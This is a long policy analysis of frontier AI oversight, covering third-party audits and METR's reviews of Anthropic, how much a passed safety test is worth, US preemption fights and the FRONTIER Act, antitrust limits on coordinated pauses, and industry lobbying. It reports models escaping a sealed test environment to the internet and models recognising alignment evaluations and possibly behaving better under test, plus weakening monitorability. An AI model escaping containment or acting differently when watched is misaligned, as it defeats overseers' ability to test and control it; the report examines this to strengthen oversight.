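| Safety assessment | Microsoft's licensing plan; tests by CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute | The tests may not cover the danger, or the model may behave differently in use |

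Some plans fall between these categories. The accord's auditor would have to test a monitoring system as well as confirm that it is switched on. Illinois's auditors will mostly check compliance unless they also judge developers' frameworks. Anthropic's evaluator would examine models as well as documents, which is a step towards a safety assessment.

Pielemeier and colleagues found that OpenAI wants every state law to require independent audits, a public safety framework, and incident reports. A compliance audit best fits that combination. Mark Zuckerberg's August essay for Meta does not mention external audits, although he signed the accord seven weeks later.

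Compliance audits are the least ambitious of the three, but one might have helped in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's sealed test environment had a way out to the internet, and the company took days to notice that its models had used it. A competent security auditor could have looked for both weaknesses without understanding how the models work internally, but could not have determined whether the models would attack anyone once they got out.

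### Who chooses the auditor, and who pays

Financial auditing shows what can go wrong when a company hires its own checker. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other work. Andersen approved accounts that hid large debts, and Enron went bankrupt in 2001. Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Independent directors now hire the auditor of a listed American company, the auditor may not sell that company most kinds of consulting, and a public board inspects the audit firms. The accord gives independent directors a similar role, but nobody inspects the AI companies' auditors.

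Even under Sarbanes-Oxley, the company pays its auditor, and an experiment in India suggests that this arrangement makes audits less reliable. Factories in Gujarat normally hired their own pollution auditors. In *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them a fixed fee from a common pool and had a second team repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories then reduced their pollution.

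The Gujarat study is good evidence for assigning auditors at random, as Anthropic suggests for important cases. But the researchers in Gujarat could check a pollution reading by repeating it, and nobody can yet recheck a model's safety as reliably. Random assignment also requires a pool of competent auditors.

For now, developers choose their own evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists expertise and independence among the company's criteria. Independence means that an evaluator should hold no shares in Anthropic and not depend on it financially. The company has chosen the research group METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early talks with Hugging Face. Accenture is an odd choice given the independence criterion, because it is also Anthropic's commercial partner and helps large companies adopt Claude.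 American rules largely forbid accounting firms from having such business ties with companies they audit.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. It refuses cash from developers but accepts free use of their models for research, which would otherwise be expensive. Gyges adds that METR recently received $10 million through a programme funded by Coefficient Giving, which is backed mainly by investors in Anthropic. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors governments place inside banks. Gyges replies that a bank cannot remove its supervisor, whereas Anthropic can end METR's access at any time.

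The objection about power is sound, and only a law or a binding contract could address it. The suggestion that METR is too close to Anthropic to criticise it is weaker, because METR has publicly criticised the company several times.

### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is a pilot study of the risk from AI agents that developers use internally. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. METR has since published three reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, which show what an outside reviewer can add.

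In May, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The argument relied partly on a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model. METR thought the survey was too small and its questions too coarse to reveal much. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no", a small mistake that a reader of the published summary would probably have missed. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report alone, but it agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

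The October review assessed a more alarming risk, that models with aims of their own would cause a catastrophe. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as a best guess that the risk was low as of July, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training, called the report "far from adequate" for confidently ruling out misalignment, and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. After reading passages that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

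The reason for agreement matters more here than the agreement itself. If a model is safe because it can't yet do great harm, that reassurance no longer holds as models improve, and developers are improving them quickly.

The October reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but did not, and it removed nothing. By then it had begun to give METR much more access. According to Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, six METR employees received company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly equal to those of Anthropic's own risk teams. Under these terms, Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes and can demand redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it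 thinks a redaction was justified.

Auditors gained more access, but the public did not see more. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up the company's research. For this study, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a wider right than the October terms describe. METR published its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because that evidence might help other developers. That may well be a good reason, but readers now have to trust METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's.

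A companion paper, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but METR thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold Anthropic set for itself. A compliance auditor would have struggled with that disagreement, because whether the models had crossed the threshold was a matter of scientific judgement.

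### What a passed test is worth

A simple calculation shows how much a test can tell anyone. The numbers are illustrative, since nobody knows the real ones. Suppose one frontier model in ten has a dangerous flaw. A test catches 60 percent of flawed models and correctly passes 95 percent of sound ones. Out of 1,000 models:

| | Fail | Pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Sound | 45 | 855 | 900 |
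| Total | 105 | 895 | 1,000 |

Of the 895 models that pass, 40 have a dangerous flaw, or about 4.5 percent. That is less than half the risk before testing, but it is far too high for a flaw that could start a pandemic. Failing is also informative, since 57 percent of the models that fail are flawed. The other 43 percent are sound, and their developers could fairly object if failing the test were enough to keep those models off the market.

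A second test with the same accuracy would lower the chance of a flaw to about 1.9 percent if its mistakes were unrelated to the first test's. If both tests miss the same flawed models for the same reason, the second adds almost nothing.

One such shared reason is that a model may recognise a test and could then behave better than it would in ordinary use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that awareness of evaluations may be more common than the company believes.

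The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in nearly every case that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its makers intend. A model may correctly guess that it is being tested and still behave as it would have anyway, but the tester can't easily tell whether it has. If a model had a 10 percent chance of being flawed before the test, and awareness reduced the share of flawed models that the test catches from 60 to 20 percent, a pass would lower that chance only to 8.6 percent.

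Developers also monitor models in use, often by having one AI review another's actions and the reasoning it writes as it works. This could catch problems that tests before release missed. Experts interviewed for AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, published in May, discussed how such oversight might degrade. By December the institute was measuring that degradation. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that make a model possible to monitor were weakening, some faster than expected.

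### Whether an imperfect audit helps

In the example, a test with serious faults still stops 60 dangerous models out of 100 if developers hold back every model that fails. Audits also change what companies do. A company that expects an outsider to read its survey answers has reason to count them properly, and METR expected Anthropic to revise its February report after the review. An outside evaluator may also notice something unrelated to the formal question, such as an alarm that nobody answers.

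The case against is that people may treat a pass as proof, as investors did with credit ratings before the 2008 crisis. Suppose a pass persuades developers to drop other precautions, so that each flawed model does three times as much harm. The 40 flawed models that get through would then do as much harm as 120 did before, leaving the public worse off than with no test. Gyges makes a similar argument about politics, that a weak check that looks like regulation can take the place of real regulation.

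Both effects are real, and which is larger depends mostly on what happens after a pass. METR's reviews do little to encourage false confidence, because the reviewers explain what they doubted and what they could not publish. A certificate that says only "passed" would encourage much more. An audit therefore seems worth having as one piece of evidence among several. But a pass seems a poor reason to relax safeguards and, for the gravest risks, not enough on its own to justify a release. What a government may do after a failed test depends on its legal powers.

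### Too few assessors and no common standard

Nobody knows how many people are qualified to assess a frontier model, partly because no authority licenses them yet. The known teams are small. METR, for example, has about 35 employees, according to the figure Gyges cites. If each of the accord's six companies wanted six resident evaluators, as Anthropic has, they would need 36 in total, about as many people as METR employs.

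The US government's own testing body, CAISI, is not much better placed. Congress gave it up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Anthropic's proposed rules would apply to developers whose yearly research spending reaches $1 billion, 100 times that amount. A bill that a House committee approved in June would authorise $20 million a year for CAISI until 2032. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that sum insufficient and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody could yet say what the right amount was. He also proposed and withdrew an amendment to lift the bill's limit on how many top technical experts CAISI could hire, so the size of its future staff is also unsettled.

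CAISI's workload is growing. The agreements it signed in May cover new models from Google, Microsoft and xAI, although its parent agency later removed the announcement without explanation, CIO Dive reports. Britain's AISI is probably better equipped. It calls itself the world's largest government team for AI safety and security research, and it studied more than 30 frontier systems in two years, according to an AISI trends report. Developers release new models so often that even this team has to choose which ones to examine.

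Companies may try to fill the gap with AI. Anthropic's August risk report includes a section in which Claude reviews the company's assessment of the risk from its own models. A model can check arithmetic and find gaps in an argument much faster than a person can, but its assessment is least useful for judging whether models like it are trustworthy.

Audits of frontier models lack a common standard, and more staff would not fix that. Accountants check a company's books against rules that also apply to its competitors, so two competent auditors should reach similar conclusions. Evaluators of frontier models mostly design their own tests and decide how much evidence is enough. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of Hugging Face, said of METR's new access that expertise and repeatable tests matter too (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026)). Repeatable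 tests would let a second team check the first team's results, which is the closest equivalent to the second pollution reading in Gujarat.

Lawmakers have left little time to develop one, since California's requirements for private verifiers and Illinois's first compulsory audits are both due in 2028.

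## National or state rules in the United States

Illinois's compulsory audits might never take place, because Congress could override the state's law before 2028. Preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, has been part of the main federal AI proposals since 2025 and has helped to defeat or stall several of them. Republican leaders and many large AI companies want one national set of rules. Many Democrats and safety groups refuse to give up the state laws, which are the only binding American rules written for frontier safety, for federal rules that might be weaker. Companies have little reason to support a bill that only adds federal duties to the state ones, but a bill that overrides state laws loses the support of the people who most want regulation.

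### Ceilings and floors

A federal rule can be a floor, which lets states set stricter requirements, or a ceiling, which does not. If Congress gave developers 72 hours to report an incident, a state could still require reports within 24 hours under a floor, but not under a ceiling. American law already uses both: federal medical privacy rules are a floor, so states can protect patients more strictly, while the FAA's rules on airliner design are a ceiling, so states may not add their own requirements.

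The best argument for a ceiling is that a developer trains a model once and offers it everywhere, so it will usually follow the strictest state's rules across the country. Californians could then be setting rules for Texans, who cannot vote in California. National security strengthens the argument. Judging whether a model could help someone attack the power grid may require classified information that state offices lack, and each additional office that holds reports on a model's weaknesses is another place they could be stolen from. But only three states have passed frontier safety laws, and those laws are nearly identical, so the patchwork of rules that companies complain about mostly does not exist yet for frontier models.

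Supporters of a floor reply that Congress has passed nothing, so a ceiling would have protected nobody so far. States can also try ideas that Congress later copies. The leading federal bill now includes two ideas from New York, a 72-hour deadline for incident reports and a register of developers, and one from Illinois, yearly audits. A permanent ceiling would end such experiments while the technology is changing quickly.

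### Two failed moratoriums and an executive order

In 2025 House Republicans added a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws to their budget bill. According to *Who gets to regulate AI?*, an explainer by Addicting Info's anonymous editorial team, the Senate removed it by 99 votes to one after objections from both parties, including Republican governors worried about child safety and states' rights. The moratorium was easy to oppose because it offered no federal safety rules in exchange. Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, reported a second attempt that November, which also failed.

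President Trump then acted without Congress, signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. It required the attorney general to create an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. States whose AI laws the administration judged "onerous" would also lose access to some federal broadband money (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

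Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argued that the president has no authority to eliminate state laws. He is right on that narrow point, because an executive order directs federal agencies and cannot cancel a state statute. The task force has to persuade a judge that a state law violates the Constitution or conflicts with existing federal law.

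The order does not seem to have deterred many legislatures. In June, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that states were increasingly regulating AI six months after Trump's warning. Illinois's governor signed the state's frontier AI law the following month.

### What the courts have decided so far

The administration's main test case has not produced a ruling on the original law it challenged. In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block Colorado's 2024 AI Act, which dealt with discrimination by systems used for decisions such as hiring and lending. The Justice Department joined the case, arguing that preventing unequal outcomes would force companies to consider race, sex and religion, in violation of the Equal Protection Clause. In May Colorado replaced the act with a narrower law based mostly on notifying people. EPIC complained that the change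 removed "many important safety and testing requirements". In late October the two sides were still litigating over what remained, according to Addicting Info.

A lawsuit can therefore weaken a state law before any court rules on it. But the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois do not require developers to prevent unequal outcomes, so their opponents would need different arguments from those used against Colorado's law.

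One possible ground for challenging these laws is freedom of speech, because they make companies publish statements. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that required social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. SB 53 mainly requires facts about testing and safeguards, and that requirement is easier to defend, but a developer's explanation of which risks it finds unacceptable is closer to an opinion.

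Another argument is that one state may not burden the whole country's trade. This argument became harder to win in 2023, when the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, even though farmers outside California bore most of the cost.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) voted on 1 July to seek comments on a policy statement that offers another theory of preemption, under which a law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". EPIC responded that the agency has no such power. The statement would be weak support for a challenge to SB 53, because it concerns the accuracy of AI systems' output, while SB 53 covers what developers report to the state. Broadband Breakfast indicates that neither the task force nor the FTC's theory had led to a court ruling on preemption by late November.

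### The three-year offer of June 2026

On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft Great American AI Act that proposed new federal duties for frontier developers in exchange for a three-year ban on state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. States could still regulate how people use AI. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Trahan's office expected the draft to override a California law on disclosing training data and part of another on watermarks.

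Her office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier safety laws, a gentler word than "preempt". Congress would impose similar duties and let state attorneys general enforce them. But the draft did not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it.

Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the draft turned "the current floor on state AI legislation" into a federal ceiling and called preemption a "generational mistake". His group had already started advertising against it in Trahan's state. The House Democrats' commission on AI opposed the draft within hours, according to DLA Piper's *US Federal*. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reports that industry and labour groups also objected.

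The expiry date was a better idea than this reception suggests, because it would have forced Congress to revisit the ban after three years, by which time the technology would have changed a great deal. The ban's weakness was that it covered any state law on AI development, including on subjects where the draft imposed no comparable federal duty.

### What the FRONTIER Act would require

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's break-in became national news, the same sponsors introduced the frontier safety part as a separate bill, H.R. 9925, the FRONTIER Act. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into three tiers. Each tier also has the duties of the tiers above it in the table.

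| Tier | Who belongs to it | Added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report with each new model; report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Over three years, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework; pass through a yearly compliance audit; summarise risks from internal use, normally every three months; register and name major owners |
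| Very large | Over three years, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Hire a licensed evaluator to judge whether its framework and safeguards are adequate |

A new under secretary of commerce for AI security would run the system and set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, which no state does in comparable detail. This official could raise the thresholds but not lower them, so if better methods let a developer build a dangerous model with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, Congress would have to pass another law to cover it. A laboratory that sold nothing would stay in the bottom tier however much it spent, because it would not meet the revenue test.

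**Incidents.** The federal definition of a critical safety incident is wider than the states'. Loss of control of a frontier model and unauthorised access to its weights both count, even if nobody is hurt. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that three of the four kinds of incident require no harm. OpenAI would probably have had to report the July break-in within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had happened, although California's law required no report. If an incident puts life in imminent danger, the developer must tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours.

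Representative Erin Houchin, a co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, said the break-in was "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors" (Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). But the bill would still keep such an incident mostly out of public view, because reports are confidential and the department's first anonymised summary is not due until January 2028.

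**Audits.** A large developer and its compliance auditor must not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee must not depend on the result. A very large developer's evaluator reports to the government at least every six months and must also examine models that only the company's staff use. The developer has 14 days to say how it will fix any problems, and the evaluator then has seven days to say whether the fixes are adequate.

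The standard for adequacy is loose. A developer's safeguards are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model would bring $100 billion of benefits but had a 1 percent chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage would be $10 billion, so an evaluator could approve the model, even though the people who would suffer the damage might receive few of the benefits. Licensed evaluators, even careless ones, would be immune from claims over a catastrophe unless their wilful misconduct killed or seriously injured someone.

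**Penalties.** The maximum fine for most violations is $1 million, as in California, but each day counts as a new violation. A developer that skipped required safety work for a month could owe about $30 million. This is a much stronger deterrent than California's, but it would not stop a company that expected to gain $50 million by launching a month early. The fine for operating without registering is $10,000 a day.

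**Emergency orders.** The commerce secretary could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The order would work as follows:

1. The secretary issues a provisional order, normally after giving the developer a chance to fix the problem. The order lasts up to 45 days.
2. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing inside the department, which must decide within 30 days. The secretary has to show adequate evidence.
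3. After the hearing, or if the developer does not ask for one, the secretary may issue a final order with written reasons. It lasts 90 days and can be renewed only on new findings.
4. The developer may then challenge the order in a federal court in Washington. Breaking an order costs up to $10 million a day, and doing so wilfully can mean prison.

Officials may not use any other power to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. This limit is only a partial response to the June export-control order against Anthropic. That ban lasted 18 days, and a provisional order could last more than twice as long before a court could review its merits. An administration could also cite a different ground, such as use by foreign militaries, and argue that the limit does not apply.

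In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, an organisation that works on AI auditing, called the bill the strongest AI safety proposal to date and praised its narrower preemption. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* makes the practical complaint that only one line in the bill's definitions creates the official who has to write all these rules, most of them within 180 days.

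### What the states would lose

The July bill forbids states to impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits of how developers handle those risks, and incident reporting. States keep their general laws, such as consumer protection, and can still protect children, regulate how businesses use AI and set conditions for their own purchases. The ban is much narrower than the one in the June draft, but it has no expiry date.

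The word "new" could by itself lead to a lawsuit. California might argue that SB 53's duties are not new, since they took effect before the federal act. The sponsors clearly meant otherwise, as the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes the clause as aimed at statutes such as California's, New York's and Illinois's. California's protection for whistleblowers would probably survive because it is outside the three areas, and so would its voluntary certification scheme, which imposes no duty on developers.

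The clause seems to contain two mistakes. First, it has no starting date, so it would presumably apply as soon as the president signed the act. Developers would then have a year to publish their federal frameworks, and the department would have six months to open a channel for incident reports, so California's rules could lapse before their replacements began. Second, the clause would stop states from requiring incident reports for any AI model, while the federal duty to report covers only models above 10²⁶ operations. States therefore could not require developers to report break-ins by smaller models, and the act would not require it either.

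State attorneys general could still choose to receive the federal reports and sue developers for breaking the act. But if the US attorney general sued over the same violation, the state's case would have to wait. A federal government friendly to a company could therefore delay a state's case by suing first and proceeding slowly.

### Trahan's November revision

On 19 November Trahan published a plan to replace the July bill's ceiling with what she calls "floor preemption", under which the federal act would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in place. Her revision would also set up an Office of AI Security, which would address the complaint about the single line. The government could assign evaluators to developers, so developers could not pick lenient ones. The revision would also add corrective orders, which would require a company to fix a problem before it became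 an emergency.

With a federal floor, it can be hard to decide when a state law is "more protective". Suppose a state required reports within 24 hours, but only when someone had been injured. Its deadline would be stricter than the federal one, but it would cover fewer incidents. If a court compared the laws as a whole, it might strike down the entire state rule. If it compared them clause by clause, a developer would have to follow the stricter part of each, which is the patchwork that companies fear. Medical privacy law handles this by defining what makes a state rule more stringent, and Congress could do the same here.

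The floor seems better while the federal system is untested. A ceiling would be easier to justify later, if it covered only particular duties that the federal government had shown it could enforce and had an expiry date like the one in the June draft.

### What the companies want

Companies differ on how much federal regulation they would accept in return for preemption of state laws. Nvidia's Jensen Huang has warned that state-by-state regulation would bring the industry to a halt. In March 2025, OpenAI asked the White House to exempt companies from binding state laws if they voluntarily cooperated with the federal government.

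OpenAI has since moved to what it calls "reverse federalism". States would pass matching laws without waiting for Congress, and those laws could become the model for a national one. The company published its own federal blueprint on 2 June, in the same week as the Obernolte–Trahan draft, according to the Institute for Security and Technology. Something similar has already happened, since three states used one template and the FRONTIER Act borrows heavily from it. The approach would give companies most of the benefits of a single standard without removing anyone's protection in the meantime. But states that agree to match each other can no longer experiment much, and a company that helps write the template has reason to keep its requirements modest.

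Anthropic has accepted preemption only if Congress replaces the state laws with a real federal standard. Amodei opposed the ten-year moratorium in 2025 as too blunt, but wrote that a national transparency standard could supersede state rules once it existed. The condition is reasonable, but its effect depends on who judges whether the federal standard is strong enough. The company has since promised to rewrite the section on state laws in its leaked draft bill.

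### What changes in January 2027

Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects that the midterms will not end the patchwork of state laws but could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight. Democrats will choose the committee chairs and decide which bills get a vote, so a moratorium on state AI laws without a federal standard to replace them, like the one proposed in 2025, has little chance. Trahan will be in the majority, so a federal minimum that states can exceed is more likely to reach the House floor than it was in July.

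But she will have to start again, because bills that have not passed expire with the old Congress on 3 January. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no action on H.R. 9925 after its referral to two committees on the day it was introduced. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats will still need votes from Republicans, many of whom want a ceiling.

President Trump can veto a bill that keeps stronger state laws, and Congress would need two-thirds of both chambers to override him. His executive order and its task force do not depend on Congress and will continue, as will the state laws. New York's and Illinois's laws take effect on 1 January, two days before the new Congress meets. Each month that developers spend complying with them weakens the claim that developers cannot comply.

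## What keeps companies and governments from agreeing

Even if the new Congress settles whether states or Washington should regulate frontier AI, other obstacles to agreement will remain. Antitrust law may forbid companies to slow down together. Companies and their allies spend heavily to shape the rules, and many people distrust the developers who ask for regulation. Experts also disagree about how likely a catastrophe is. Governments could reduce most of these problems on their own, unlike the problem of the race with China.

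### Why a joint slowdown may be illegal

Antitrust law is meant to keep companies competing. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, bans agreements that restrain trade. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains that courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing their benefits to competition against their harms. But a few kinds are illegal "per se", so courts condemn them without hearing any justification. Agreements to limit output are a standard example, and a joint pause is, in form, an agreement by competitors to stop developing and selling new products.

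A safety motive may not protect an agreement between AI companies from antitrust law. In 1978 an engineers' association argued before the US Supreme Court that it had banned competitive bidding because price competition would endanger public safety. The court rejected this defence because Congress had already decided that competition serves the public. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about AI, because a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who never bought the product. A company that relied on that argument and lost could owe three times the damage its customers suffered.

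The risk depends on how a pause works. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed a scheme in which a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous abilities stops work on it and notifies the others. They then pause work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger. Felstead compares several versions of the scheme and adds the option of a statute:

| Arrangement | Do rivals agree with each other? | Antitrust risk | Would it restrain rivals? |
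|---|---|---|---|
| Each developer decides alone whether to pause | No | Low | No |
| Each signs a contract with the same auditor, which triggers pauses | Indirectly | Medium | Yes, while the contracts last |
| Developers sign a pausing agreement | Yes | High | Yes, if they keep to it |
| A statute requires a pause at a set danger level | No | Very low | Yes, if the statute covers them |

No one would trust a joint pause by companies without notification, verification and penalties for leaving, but those same features would help a plaintiff prove that an illegal agreement existed.

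### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei published his essay on pacing, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI in federal court in California. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that they want to represent paying subscribers nationwide. They argue that the companies agreed to slow down and that this would make subscriptions less valuable.

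The plaintiffs say most of the coordination took place on 12 September, the day Amodei's essay appeared and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly supported it. They also cite the *Pacing the Frontier* statement that employees signed in July. The complaint is built from the companies' public statements (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*).

That looks like weak evidence. Since 2007 the Supreme Court has required plaintiffs to allege facts that suggest an actual agreement, and executives who praise the same idea have not necessarily promised each other anything. According to *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026), Altman's firmest commitment that day was to match Anthropic's promise on outside evaluators, which does not limit anyone's output. Still, plaintiffs rarely have evidence as useful as a public invitation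 to coordinate that three rivals welcomed within hours. Even if the suit fails, it may make the companies' lawyers more cautious.

The plaintiffs accept that a company may slow down on its own and that companies may ask the government for regulation or an exemption. Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model to improve the next one should therefore be legally safe, as long as Anthropic chose it independently.

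### Whether a waiver or guidance would help

Amodei had foreseen the problem and, in his essay, asked the government to mediate talks between companies or at least "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI would welcome consistent federal safety requirements, but that "we do not believe we need to wait for an antitrust exemption". Both may be right, because they seem to have had different activities in mind. An agreement on when to train the next model would limit what companies sell, while comparing test methods would not. Evan Miller, a lawyer at Vinson & Elkins, also thinks companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests (*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*).

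US officials have shown little sympathy for the request for an antitrust exemption. Senator Josh Hawley said "there is no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an exemption. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for regulation and antitrust exemptions at the same time, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The administration called the request "moat-digging", or an attempt to keep competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. That article describes a request for a broad exemption, which is more than Amodei asked for in his essay. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse" and propose structured safety talks instead.

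The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (17 November 2026) asked a panel of antitrust experts whether a coordinated slowdown needs special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption but saw value in guidance from the FTC and the Justice Department. One warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another feared that once regulators accepted safety as an excuse for less competition, they would accept other social goals too. The Chamber is a business lobby and summarised the answers without giving numbers, so the report is useful for understanding the arguments but gives only a rough idea of opinion in the field.

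Several of the experts suggested a business review letter. A company describes its plan to the Justice Department, which then says whether it currently intends to sue. General guidance can help too. In 2014 the two agencies said that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to break the law, and companies have relied on that since. In 2024 the agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration, which dated from 2000, and they are now rewriting them. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, has asked the agencies to include safe harbours for work on AI safety and cybersecurity.

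All these tools bind only the agencies, so subscribers and state attorneys general could still sue after a favourable letter. An informal waiver of the kind Amodei seems to want would have the same gap unless an act of Congress backed it. The Defense Production Act does let the government approve some agreements between companies and gives them a defence against antitrust suits. The government used it for medical supplies in 2020, but it is meant to help companies supply more, and a slowdown would do the opposite. An American waiver also wouldn't cover European law, and Constantin notes that companies have nobody in Europe to ask for one.

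Antitrust law is a serious obstacle to a binding agreement to pause, but a fairly small one to most other safety work. A statute that required developers to stop at a defined danger level would remove the obstacle, because developers would be obeying the law rather than conspiring with each other. It would also deal with the prisoner's dilemma, which an antitrust exemption would not. When campaigners called for a six-month pause in 2023, no developer stopped.

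### Lobbying and election money

Lobbying spending is easier to measure than the influence it has. In reports filed with Congress for 2025, Meta disclosed spending about $26 million on federal lobbying, while OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed about $3 million each. Anthropic's figure was more than four times what it spent in 2024. Meta's figure covers all its federal lobbying, including on privacy and child safety, so the gap overstates how much more it spends on AI lobbying. Chatham House reports that the whole digital industry spent $175 million on lobbying in Brussels in 2025, over 50 percent more than four years earlier.

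AI money has also gone into the 2026 midterm elections, through political committees that may raise unlimited sums as long as they do not coordinate with candidates:

| Donors or committee | Early sum | What they want |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future, whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman | $125 million raised in 2025, by its own count | Light national rules in place of state laws |
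| Meta's own committees | $65 million for state races, as reported in February 2026 | State politicians friendly to AI |
| Anthropic, to the non-profit Public First Action | $20 million in February 2026 | Candidates who support AI safeguards |

These sums date from before most of the campaign, so they understate the final totals. They also combine money received with money promised. Official filings are incomplete because a super PAC must name its donors to the Federal Election Commission, but a non-profit such as Public First Action usually doesn't have to. The public knows about Anthropic's gift because the company announced it. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation also helps lead Public First Action, so his group's criticism of federal bills comes from a participant in the political contest.

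The figures show that the companies disagree enough to fund opposing sides, but not what the money achieved. In November 2025 Leading the Future said it would oppose Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act who was running for Congress. The governor signed the act a month later, after legislators had agreed to much lower fines. The announcement may not explain that change, because the governor also wanted New York's law to resemble California's, and companies had lobbied her directly for months. Election results don't settle whether the money worked either. Candidates lose for many reasons, and spending against a candidate who wins may still discourage other legislators from sponsoring similar bills.

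There is better evidence that money buys access. In an experiment published in 2016, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman had a campaign group request meetings with members of Congress. When the offices learned that the attendees were donors, senior officials were at least three times as likely to meet them. Access does not guarantee votes, however. Some of the richest companies in the world favoured national rules, but the industry's side lost the Senate vote on the 2025 moratorium by 99 to one.

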